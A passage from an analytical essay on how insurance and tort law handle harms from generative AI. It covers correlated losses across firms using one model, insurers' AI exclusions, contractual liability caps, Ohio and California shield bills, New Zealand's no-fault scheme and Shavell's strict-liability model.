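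They also say that such ratings are inherently subjective, and the rating for average loss is the easiest to dispute. CSIS illustrates that rating with losses ranging from C$812, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But no insurer would use one average for both. Injuries from mistranslated discharge sheets, for example, might have a fairly stable average cost. Much of this failure comes from treating generative AI as a single risk, but the other two failures are harder to dismiss.

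### What the customer knows and the insurer doesn't

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure. Suppose half of an insurer's customers read their agents' transcripts every week and cause $1,000 of claims a year each, while the other half never read them and cause $9,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everybody $5,000. Many of the careful firms leave because that price is too high for them, so the average claim among the remaining customers rises and the insurer has to raise its price again. Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a firm stops reading its transcripts once somebody else pays for the accidents.

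Jia and colleagues found hints of adverse selection in a February 2025 survey of 600 people who buy insurance for their organisations or influence the decision. They surveyed 100 people in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Demand for AI cover was higher among firms that used generative AI often and among firms that had already had a severe failure with it. Frequent minor failures didn't have the same effect.

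Insurers can cope with this pattern when they can observe how firms differ. A firm that uses AI for a million tasks has more reason to want cover than one that uses it for a thousand, but the insurer can ask how many tasks there are and charge accordingly. Differences it can't observe, such as whether anyone acts on the alerts, are more dangerous. According to CSIS, a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the London insurance market found that insurers were collecting little data on their clients' use of AI. Some have since started to ask. Beazley's underwriters, for example, now ask applicants structured questions about AI governance.

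More than 90% of the 600 respondents wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Carrier Management (2025) reported from the charts that about half would add 10–20% to their organisation's whole insurance bill, and more than 15% would add over 20%. Jia and colleagues themselves found these figures surprisingly high and advised caution. Respondents could say yes without committing any money, and all of them came from organisations that already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance. Still, even far fewer real buyers would be enough for a market, so lack of demand is probably not what keeps insurers away.

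Residual harm creates little moral hazard of its own, since reasonable care wouldn't have prevented it. But an insurer that wants to cover careful firms' bad luck without paying for other firms' carelessness has to tell the two apart. To do that, it needs the same internal records a court would need, including some before anything has gone wrong.

### Why a larger pool doesn't help when customers share a model

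An insurer's usual protection against a bad year is to have more customers. How well this works depends on whether their losses are related.

Suppose each of *n* policyholders has a yearly loss with standard deviation σ, which measures how far the loss typically strays from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two policyholders' losses. It is 0 if the losses have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss, which is the square of its standard deviation, is *n*σ² for the policyholders taken singly plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² for all the pairs. Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss:

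σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

| Policyholders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1σ | 0.14σ | 0.33σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.10σ | 0.32σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.10σ | 0.32σ |

When losses are unrelated, having a hundred times as many customers makes the average loss per customer ten times steadier. At a correlation of 0.1, growing from 10,000 customers to a million barely helps, because the standard deviation of the average can never fall below σ√ρ, where σ is the standard deviation of one customer's loss and ρ is the correlation. Those 10,000 customers give the insurer no more stability than ten unrelated ones would. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two firms, makes the average for 10,000 customers ten times less steady than it would be if their losses were unrelated. CSIS writes that a pool of firms using the same model turns out to be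 one large customer. That is literally true only at a correlation of 1, but an insurer whose pool is equivalent to ten unrelated customers isn't much better off.

The worked example is worse for an insurer than any case in the table. If the shared fault injures one person at each of the 10,000 deployers, that fault accounts for about half of the variation in each deployer's losses, so the correlation between any two deployers' losses is about 0.5. An insurer covering only the isolated errors expects to pay $20 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If it also covers the shared fault, the expected payment doubles to $40 million and the standard deviation rises to about $200 million.

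The insurer must keep $2 billion available every year to cover a loss it expects about once a century. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to collect $100 million a year for them on top of the $20 million expected loss. Covering the shared fault then costs 12 cents a task instead of 2.

In practice it would cost less, because the same $2 billion can also cover hurricanes and factory fires, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as the AI fault. Insurers share large risks with reinsurers such as Swiss Re partly for this reason. But Jia and colleagues warn that one AI failure may hit many kinds of policy at once. A model that writes faulty code could lead to claims on cyber and professional policies, as well as those that protect company directors. Much of an insurer's other business might therefore incur losses from the same failure,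 even though hurricane losses would still be unrelated.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI, and it isn't fixed. If deployers split evenly among four unrelated models, each with its own 1% chance of a fault, some fault would occur in about 4% of years, but it would cost $500 million instead of $2 billion. The expected loss would stay the same, and the part of the standard deviation due to shared faults would fall by half. The benefit would be smaller if the models had the same faults, as they might if their developers trained them on similar data. Releasing updates to a few customers at a time would also help.

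### Exclusions in force and on the way

Most business insurance policies written before generative AI became common don't mention it, so they may cover AI accidents by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). According to a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in policies that weren't designed to cover them (reported in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells AI insurance and would gain if firms doubted their ordinary cover, although researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the study.

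In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three forms from ISO's parent company, Verisk.

| Form | Cover it removes where the harm arises out of generative AI |
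|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the cover for a firm's products and completed work |

CG 40 47 is the form that would matter to the neighbour above the blocked flue. If the boiler company were American and its insurer had added this form to the policy, the insurer would probably pay her nothing, even if the company had been plainly careless. She could then collect only what the company itself could afford.

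The form defines generative AI broadly, as a learning system or model that can create content or responses. Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusions apply to. In one of his examples, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line passes a whole defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims. The parties could dispute whether the camera's "pass" counts as a response. Another insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed wording that avoids this question by excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a firm could lose its cover because an opponent wrongly said that it had used AI.

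American insurers generally need state regulators' approval to add AI exclusions to their policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, and the news site The Information reported in April that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests. That figure doesn't show how many policies now contain an exclusion. AIG, for instance, asked for permission but said it had no current plans to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks adoption will follow the filings. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by mid-November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked theirs. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their insurance already covered generative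 AI, and many of them may have been right in February 2025.

ISO is also drafting exclusions for AI agents. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed this on 10 July 2026, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### What firms can still buy

Some insurers now sell cover that explicitly includes AI. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, according to CSIS, which considers these limits tiny beside lawsuits running into the billions. That is true for a developer, but $25 million is ample for a hospital facing one $200,000 injury. The hospital is more likely to struggle to find a policy that fits. For example, an AI extension that AXA XL introduced in 2024 covers firms that develop or run their own generative models but not firms that use someone else's, such as ChatGPT,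 which is what most deployers do.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if an AI system does worse than an error rate the insurer and the customer agreed on. Nobody has to prove carelessness, but the policy doesn't guarantee compensation for residual harm. Suppose the hospital had agreed on one dangerous mistake in five million discharge sheets, and the model made three. The policy would pay the hospital, but a patient would still need a legal claim to get any of the money. If the model made exactly one mistake, as expected, the policy would pay nothing.

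Developers have a harder time getting enough coverage. The broker Aon arranged coverage for OpenAI of reportedly up to $300 million, which is small for a large company, since some can insure their buildings for billions. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity, the money that insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk, for model providers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive can set money aside in good years, but unless it buys reinsurance it adds no outside money, so a loss that would ruin the parent would ruin the captive too.

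Developers' contracts can cap what they owe customers at very low amounts. OpenAI's standard business terms set the cap at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A clinic paying $30,000 a year could therefore recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI after a $200,000 injury, and would have to seek the rest from its own insurer. CSIS notes that the large developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, which they promise to cover for their customers.

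### Claims so far

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but past AI claims give them little basis for pricing residual harm. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which deepfakes and copyright were the leading categories and deployers barely appeared. A harmful deepfake usually has a wrongdoer behind it, and a developer that trains a model on copyrighted books has chosen to do so. Such a choice led to Anthropic's payment, which Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history.

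American courts had received more than 700 lawsuits involving generative AI by the end of 2025, and year-over-year growth had accelerated to 137%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). These lawsuits give insurers good reason to worry about AI in general, but an actuary could not use them to estimate how often a specific error occurs, such as a discharge sheet losing the word "not". They will also undercount residual harm, because lawyers have little reason to take a case in which every defendant was careful.

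### Whether AI will follow cyber insurance

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect explicit cover to grow as cyber insurance did. The cyber market also began with piecemeal cover, and they now put it at $16.6 billion in the United States alone. They would also divide AI liability into categories, so that doubts about insuring one, such as copyright, need not affect cover for another, such as bodily injury.

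The history of cyber insurance largely supports the view that the AI exclusions of 2026 are a normal early stage, in which insurers remove a risk from policies that weren't priced to cover it and start insuring it separately. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers removed computer-related losses from their general policies while specialists sold separate cover. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies such as Target and Equifax, gave the industry the claims data it had lacked.

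Splitting AI into categories also answers the objection that AI losses have no stable average. The law may be more settled than insurers fear. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions, which found that American judges have mostly applied existing doctrines to AI. That should help insurers with pricing, but it won't help the victims of residual harm, because existing doctrines often require proof of negligence.

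Silent cover is a weaker part of the argument because CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, which Abraham and Sharkey think insurers can handle separately. But CSIS overstates the opposite case. It counts 90 of 112 combinations as excluded in a grid of 14 AI-related perils and eight kinds of policy. Many of those combinations wouldn't be expected to have cover anyway, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. The grid also comes from work Aon published in 2023, before the new forms existed, and it shows bodily injury as covered.

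Time is another difficulty. Cyber insurance has existed in "substantive form" for only about 20 years, and as a solution for large enterprises for about ten, according to an expert in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. CSIS argues that AI is spreading too fast to wait that long for insurance to develop. Lyons thinks the same sequence is already moving faster with AI, and specialist AI policies were indeed on sale before the standard exclusions appeared.

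The main doubt about the cyber insurance precedent concerns correlated losses. CSIS argues that cyber losses stay within each organisation's own systems, whereas a fault in a widely used model has no such boundary. But CSIS itself cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. Cyber insurers have therefore faced shared failures and stayed in business, which supports Abraham and Sharkey's argument. This doesn't settle the matter, because the market's total premiums are a poor guide to its losses in the worst possible year.

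In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that the cyber insurance market grew but largely failed to make its customers safer. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to gather it.

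Their criticism is compatible with Abraham and Sharkey's prediction, since people can buy plenty of insurance that doesn't improve safety. The criticism also matters less for residual harm than for harm caused by carelessness. Even a perfect inspection would find nothing further worth fixing at a firm that already took reasonable care. The insurer could make accidents rarer only by discovering a new precaution or by charging enough per task to make the firm use AI less.

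Trout, who works at AIUC, is more hopeful about safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that injure outsiders, because customers punish a company for a bad product more readily than for harm to strangers. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for a few large developers, who would ideally own it jointly. This arrangement is unlikely to arise unless governments make such insurance compulsory.

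### Uninsurable, unpriced and capped losses

People who call AI "uninsurable" may mean that no insurer could ever cover the loss, that no insurer yet knows what to charge, or that insurers will cover only part of it. These situations call for different remedies.

A loss is uninsurable in principle if insurers could not credibly promise to cover it at any premium. An AI disaster that cost more than all the world's insurers and reinsurers own would qualify, because they would fail along with their customers. Deliberate harm is also uninsurable, because a firm that can insure itself against harm it intends to cause has no reason to hold back. The mistranslated discharge sheet, and even the $2 billion fault, fall into neither category.

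Isolated errors are mostly unpriced. If hospitals reported every injury, an insurer would see about 100 in the first year and could estimate the true rate to within about 20% either way. But such injuries are easy to miss, so the reports are hard to get. Developers also keep changing their models, so last year's rate may not apply to this year's version. In a contribution to the Geneva Association's study, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine describes the same difficulty in deciding when to assess an evolving model. Better records would solve much of this problem without public money.

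If the law made the developer pay for isolated errors, the developer might not want to insure against them. A deployer with a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss benefits from sharing that risk with others, but the developer's total losses across its deployers would hardly vary from year to year, so it could budget for them.

Insurers can cover losses from a fault shared by many customers' AI systems up to a limit. Limits on individual policies don't protect an insurer from such a fault, because 10,000 customers could each claim $200,000, far below a $25 million policy limit, and together cost it $2 billion. The insurer has to cap its total payout for claims arising from the same fault, find reinsurers to take the excess, or exclude the risk. Governments have agreed to cover losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism above what private insurers would accept. No government has done so for AI, so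 the developer, the deployers or the injured would have to bear losses above the insurers' cap.

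## Leaving losses where they fall

When every firm in the chain has taken care, the injured person usually bears the loss. This is the default rule for accidents and was not designed for AI. Some lawyers think it should remain the default.

### Why moving a loss needs a reason

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended in *The Common Law* (1881) the general principle that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". A court can only move the loss from one person to another, at some expense, so Holmes wanted a reason before the state stepped in. He accepted carelessness as a reason because a careless person had a fair chance to avoid the harm. He did not think causing the harm was enough, since everybody has to act, most action benefits the public, and any act can end in an injury that nobody could have foreseen.

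Holmes also considered having the state act as a mutual insurance company and spread the cost of accidents across all citizens, but he thought universal insurance "can be better and more cheaply accomplished by private enterprise".

Later evidence supports him on the expense of lawsuits. The Pearson Commission, which reviewed injury compensation for the British government, estimated in 1978 that delivering £1 of damages cost about 85p, compared with about 11p for £1 of social security. At the rate for damages, getting €400,000 to the neighbour above the blocked flue would cost another €340,000.

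First-party insurance is cheaper mainly because the insurer has less to investigate. The neighbour's health insurer pays the hospital whether she breathed in gas or fell off a ladder, so nobody has to reconstruct what the agent was doing that evening. She can also choose cover that suits her income. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, pointed out in 1987 that firms, by contrast, add the cost of liability to their prices. Rich and poor customers then pay the same extra amount, but the rich collect more when they are hurt because they lose higher wages.

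First-party insurance has a further advantage for AI harms. The $2 billion shared fault in the worked example would be frightening for a single liability insurer, but first-party insurance would spread the same 10,000 injuries among many health, disability and property insurers. Even if the whole $2 billion were medical bills, it would add only 0.04% to the roughly $5 trillion Americans spend on health care each year.

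### The argument applied to AI

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly leave AI to the existing law of negligence, products, contract and fraud. He thinks new technologies tend to provoke hasty statutes that age badly and favour big companies. After lifts arrived, for instance, Minnesota required licensed lift attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

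He discusses a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. Nobody can say whether the cause was the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems. One option, he writes, is to leave the law as it is, so that a person whom nobody has wronged, or who can't prove a wrong, has no legal basis for making someone else pay. In a footnote he calls private insurance the more efficient way to deal with such losses, since people already use it for car accidents and medical bills.

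Dickinson admits that this can be harsh, and he lists several alternatives for courts. They could presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness, as a court did in the litigation over Toyotas that suddenly accelerated. Or they could follow the law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal and treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and machines that do the same task. Neither would help the hospital patient much, because a hospital can defeat the presumption by proving it took care, and a translation model that errs once in five million sheets probably causes less harm than that average.

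But Dickinson also calls strict liability a "viable path" for AI systems that physically injure people. He objects mainly to legislators shifting the loss to the firm, and most of his objections would not apply if judges did so by developing existing law. His paper therefore gives only limited support to the view that victims should bear residual harm.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar conclusion about existing law. It found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not deal with AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

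### How contracts push losses down the chain

Between firms, contracts usually decide who bears the loss. In *New tech old law UKJT considers liability for AI harm*, Shoosmiths expects firms in an AI supply chain to need tort law relatively rarely, and advises them to allocate risks clearly in their agreements. A bank can do this, but a small customer generally has to accept the terms it is offered.

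Suppose a florist in Leeds pays £40 a month for a bookkeeping agent, which a software firm built on a model it rents from a developer for £300,000 a year. The agent puts the wrong year on a form, and the florist loses a £60,000 grant. Everyone was careful, so she has no claim in negligence. Suppose also that each supplier's contract promises accurate output, which is unusually generous, but caps what the supplier owes at twelve months of fees.

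The florist can recover £480. The software firm can try to recover that from the developer, but only that, because £480 is all it has lost, even though its own cap is £300,000. The low cap on the florist's claim therefore protects the developer too. The second column below assumes that the same fault costs 1,000 florists their grants.

| | One florist | 1,000 florists |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | £60,000 | £60 million |
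| Developer pays at most | £480 | £300,000 |
| Software firm is left with | £0 | £180,000 |
| Florists are left with | £59,520 | £59.52 million |

In both cases the florists bear more than 99% of the loss. They can't easily avoid the caps by suing the developer in tort, because English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss to someone who has no contract with the defendant. Business insurance might cover some of the loss, if the policy doesn't exclude losses caused by AI.

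Large developers do promise to cover copyright claims. If a photographer sues the florist over a picture that the model generated for her shop window, the developer may have agreed to defend the claim and pay any damages. This promise, called an indemnity, is often exempt from the cap. It usually has conditions, such as that the customer did not deliberately ask for a copy. Developers have good reason to treat copyright differently, because they chose the training data and can negotiate with its owners, whereas they know very little about the florist's grant.

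In England, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence, and other limits on liability in its standard terms have to be reasonable. Liability caps therefore matter most for lost money and data.

Burges Salmon, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, summarises the Taskforce's view that firms are free to divide AI risks between them. The firm adds that negotiations in practice are a different issue, and refers readers to *Risky Business*, a December 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. That difference matters for Holmes's argument. Leaving the florist with the loss would look fair if she had knowingly accepted the risk in return for a lower price, but she couldn't negotiate the cap, and nobody told her how often the agent gets a form wrong. Clifford Chance, in *Agentic AI* (2026), warned that even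 companies with lawyers may have contracts that don't cover what their AI agents do.

No liability cap limits the upstairs neighbour's claim, because she signed no contract. But she still has to show that a defendant was careless, probably the boiler company or the software firm. The Taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models would usually be less exposed to liability when the harm came from a use they could not foresee or one that someone else had tested badly.

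### Laws that would shield verified firms

Some American legislators have proposed going further than the default by protecting certain firms even from claims by people they carelessly injured. To qualify, a firm would first have to let an approved outside body check its AI system.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is the clearest example. The state attorney general would license "independent verification organizations", and firms could choose whether to use them. If a verified system injured someone through a risk that the verifier had checked, the court would presume that neither the developer nor the deployer was liable. To overcome the presumption, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. She would have to prove one of several listed kinds of misconduct, such as recklessness, misleading the verifier or ignoring its instructions,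 and that this misconduct led to her injury.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. Suppose a hospital carelessly lets its staff run the translation model on handwriting that the model can barely read. Unless the hospital had broken a promise to the verifier or a condition of the verification, an injured patient would probably lose. A careful hospital would not have been liable to her for negligence anyway. For residual harm, then, the bill would mainly shorten lawsuits and block claims that don't depend on fault, and much of its protection would go to firms that could have prevented the harm.

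The bill would also require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a system the verifier had approved caused a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, though the attorney general could first let the verifier fix the problem. The model in the worked example, which makes 100 isolated errors a year, would put its verifier's licence at risk even if nobody could reasonably make the model safer.

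At the start of September, the Ohio House's page for *House Bill 628* listed three committee hearings in March 2026 and no vote. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected the bill to affect very few court cases in the near term.

The original version of California's SB 813 offered stronger protection from liability, which was later removed. It would have made certification a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars, puts them on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered from the company or the developer. The committee's staff also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's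 sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

The staff objected that immunity forces injured people to absorb losses for which they are not responsible. That is a good objection to immunity, but it applies equally to ordinary negligence law, under which an injured person who isn't responsible for the loss still bears it if the defendant was careful.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to remove deployers from the defence and to weaken it, for certified developers, to a presumption of due care that contrary evidence could overcome. By summer 2026 even that presumption was absent from the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which describes a commission that would write standards for AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of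 that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a system for assessing AI models and mentions no protection from lawsuits.

Connecticut is trying a more modest approach through a pilot programme in Public Act 26-15. The governor announced the signing of the act on 2 June (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five outside bodies to help verify that firms comply with its AI and data privacy laws, according to the bill summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A court can treat a successful check as evidence of care and weigh it alongside the other evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for that approach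 during the debate over SB 813, since courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. It rewards a firm for submitting to inspection without putting the victim at a disadvantage from the outset. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of verification organisations, according to PolicyRisk.

Dickinson's argument gives reason to doubt Ohio's bill. The bill's special presumption for AI firms makes it a technology-specific statute, and large companies can pay for verification more easily than small ones.

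### Risks that run in one direction

The legal theorist George Fletcher gave a different account of fairness in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He thought victims should normally be compensated when the defendant exposed them to a risk greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they imposed on the defendant. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation unless one drives badly. But a pilot who crashes into a house may owe the people inside compensation even after flying carefully, because they never endangered the pilot.

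The boiler company is like the pilot because its agent exposed the neighbour to carbon monoxide, and she does nothing that exposes the company to a similar risk. The downstairs customer at least chose the company and perhaps got a cheaper service.

A defender of the default can reply that the risks will even out as more people use AI. The neighbour's own agent might send a stranger's money to the wrong account. If everyone runs agents that occasionally hurt others, they will be like motorists, and Fletcher accepted that people must put up with the ordinary background risks of living together. She may also benefit from AI without noticing, for example through lower prices.

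This reply may become convincing between people and firms that use AI to a similar extent, but it is weak between a company that handles a million conversations a year and a woman who has never used an agent. Holmes himself noted in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that most injury cases came from established businesses such as railways and factories, whose liability eventually went into the prices the public paid. He had based his 1881 argument on an individual who had to act and was unlucky, which is a poor description of a business that can forecast its accidents.

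### Who actually has insurance

The default of leaving losses with victims is much easier to defend if they are insured, but many are not. The US Census Bureau counted about 27 million Americans, or 8%, who had no health insurance at any time in 2024. Only around a third of private-sector workers can get long-term disability insurance through their jobs.

Suppose the neighbour lives in Ohio and her injury costs $200,000, made up of $90,000 in hospital bills, $70,000 in lost wages and $40,000 for pain and lasting damage. Her health plan would cover all but $5,000 of the hospital bills, and a disability policy would replace 60% of her wages.

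| Her situation | She receives | She is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Health and disability insurance | $127,000 | $73,000 |
| Health insurance only | $85,000 | $115,000 |
| No insurance, and every firm was careful | $0 | $200,000 |
| No insurance, but she proves negligence and her lawyer keeps a third | $133,000 | $67,000 |

The insurance argument is strongest when she has both policies, because she then does almost as well as she would by winning a lawsuit and gets the money sooner. Without them, she could lose the flat after the same accident.

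The usual reply is that patchy insurance is a reason to improve insurance. Even if the boiler company had used no AI agent, the bird's nest could still have blocked the flue and put her in hospital with the same bills. It would be odd to help her with them only if a language model was involved. I find this persuasive about where reform should start, but it doesn't help the uninsured while they wait for reform, and Dickinson's footnote doesn't address them.

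### No reason to do less

Under the default, a firm can also ignore the harm when it decides how much to use AI. In the worked example, where each task carries 4 cents of expected harm, a firm that gains 1 cent per extra task will keep adding tasks, even though each one leaves society 3 cents worse off. Health insurance doesn't change this, because the firm doesn't pay the premiums.

Defenders of the default can answer that 4 cents seldom matters. A hospital that saves nearly $20 on every discharge sheet would translate just as many sheets if it had to pay the 4 cents. Many uses of AI also benefit outsiders who pay nothing for them, so charging firms for all the harm but crediting them with only part of the benefit could discourage useful work. If a particular use looks excessive, a regulator can restrict it or a government can tax it without lawsuits.

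This answer works well for some uses, such as translation in hospitals, and badly for others, such as agents that send millions of messages of almost no value. A regulator would also need to know the rate of harm for each use, and firms that don't pay for injuries have little reason to count them.

### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand has tested part of Holmes's argument nationwide. Since 1 April 1974, a public scheme has compensated residents for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and they have generally been unable to sue for compensation. The Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs the scheme, now handles about two million claims a year in a country of just over five million people. Courts can still award exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

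The scheme pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces 80% of lost earnings, up to a limit and after a short waiting period. People with permanent impairments can receive a lump sum. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies, and general taxation covers people who don't earn.

The neighbour would qualify, because the statutory definition of an accident includes breathing in a gas on a specific occasion. With the same injury as in Ohio, she would receive about $146,000 in treatment and compensation for lost earnings, which is more than the successful litigant in the table receives, and she wouldn't have to show that an AI agent was involved. The hospital patient would probably qualify too, under the rules on injuries caused by medical treatment. Until Parliament dropped the requirement in 2005, many such patients had to show that a health professional had made an error.

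Holmes was therefore right that insurance can replace most injury lawsuits, but New Zealand did it through the kind of state mutual insurer he had rejected. Compulsory levies and taxes make the cover universal. A country that only stopped people from suing and left them to buy their own policies would have the same gaps as Ohio.

The scheme covers personal injury, so the florist would get nothing for her lost grant, and it generally excludes illnesses that don't result from an injury or from work. It also gives AI firms little reason to reconsider how much they release. Employers' levies depend largely on payroll and industry, so an overseas developer with no staff in New Zealand would pay nothing towards the injuries its model caused there.

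## Strict liability for harms without fault

Under strict liability, unlike under New Zealand's scheme, the developer or another firm in the chain would pay for every injury it caused, however careful it had been. A fund would also compensate victims, so the distinctive argument for strict liability is that it affects how much firms do as well as how carefully they do it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

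### Care and activity in Shavell's model

In Shavell's simplest case, the injurer decides how much care to take each time and how often to act, and the victims can do nothing to protect themselves. The neighbour asleep above the boiler is roughly in the position of those victims. Suppose the developer in the worked example can choose between the options below. The figures are in cents per task, and testing leaves the 4 cents of residual harm.

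| Precaution | Its cost | Expected harm | Developer pays under negligence | Developer pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Testing | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A person checks every task | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Testing is reasonable care because its cost and the remaining harm total 6 cents, less than the total for either alternative. Under negligence, a developer that tests pays only for the tests, while one that takes no precautions pays for the harm, so the developer tests. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both precautions and harm, so it again chooses testing, which has the lowest total.

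The two rules differ in how many tasks they lead the developer to perform. Suppose it earns 3 cents a task after paying for the tests. Under negligence it owes nothing for the remaining 4 cents of harm per task, so it performs its billion tasks, makes $30 million a year and leaves other people with $40 million of harm. Under strict liability it would owe those 4 cents and lose a cent on every task, so it stops, and society is $10 million a year better off.

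In general terms, let *x* be the spending on care per task and *h*(*x*) the expected harm per task at that level of care.

1. The best level of care, *x*\*, makes *x* + *h*(*x*) as small as possible.
2. The developer should add tasks until the benefit of one more has fallen to *x*\* + *h*(*x*\*).
3. Under negligence, a developer that spends *x*\* pays nothing else. One that spends less pays *x* + *h*(*x*), which is at least *x*\* + *h*(*x*\*) and therefore more than *x*\*. So the developer takes care, but it adds tasks until the benefit of one more has fallen to *x*\*. It has left out *h*(*x*\*), the residual harm.
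4. Under strict liability, the developer always pays *x* + *h*(*x*). It chooses *x*\* to keep that sum low, and it stops adding tasks at the right point.

The developer stops altogether only if its customers won't pay more. In Shavell's model of firms selling in a competitive market, the price includes the cost of liability. The hospital would pay the extra 4 cents and carry on, while a marketer whose automated messages earn half a cent each would stop sending them. Regulators would therefore not have to work out which uses were worth the harm.

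Strict liability also requires less information from courts. A judge who applies negligence has to know what testing costs and what it prevents. If the judge sets the standard too low, developers can meet it and do no more. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the developer, which usually knows more. It also rewards new precautions. A cheap method that halved the remaining errors would save a strictly liable developer up to $20 million a year. Under negligence, the method would save the developer nothing and would become an added expense once courts came to expect it.

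However, strict liability creates claims that wouldn't otherwise exist. At the Pearson Commission's rate of 85p in costs for every £1 of damages, delivering $40 million a year to victims would cost another $34 million. These costs don't arise if the developer stops. But if customers accept the higher price and the tasks continue, society spends $34 million a year to transfer money to victims, and the only gain in deterrence is that a few low-value uses drop out. Strict liability claims should be cheaper than the commission's average, since nobody has to argue about care. Still, for valuable uses of AI, Shavell's model gives only a weak reason to prefer strict liability, and the case for it rests mainly on compensation.

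The model is also less useful when victims can affect the risk. Shavell showed that if the risk depends on how much both injurers and victims engage in an activity, no liability rule leads both to choose the right level. For example, a bookkeeping client who knew that someone else would pay for every mistake might give the agent work that an accountant should do.

### Developers that cannot pay

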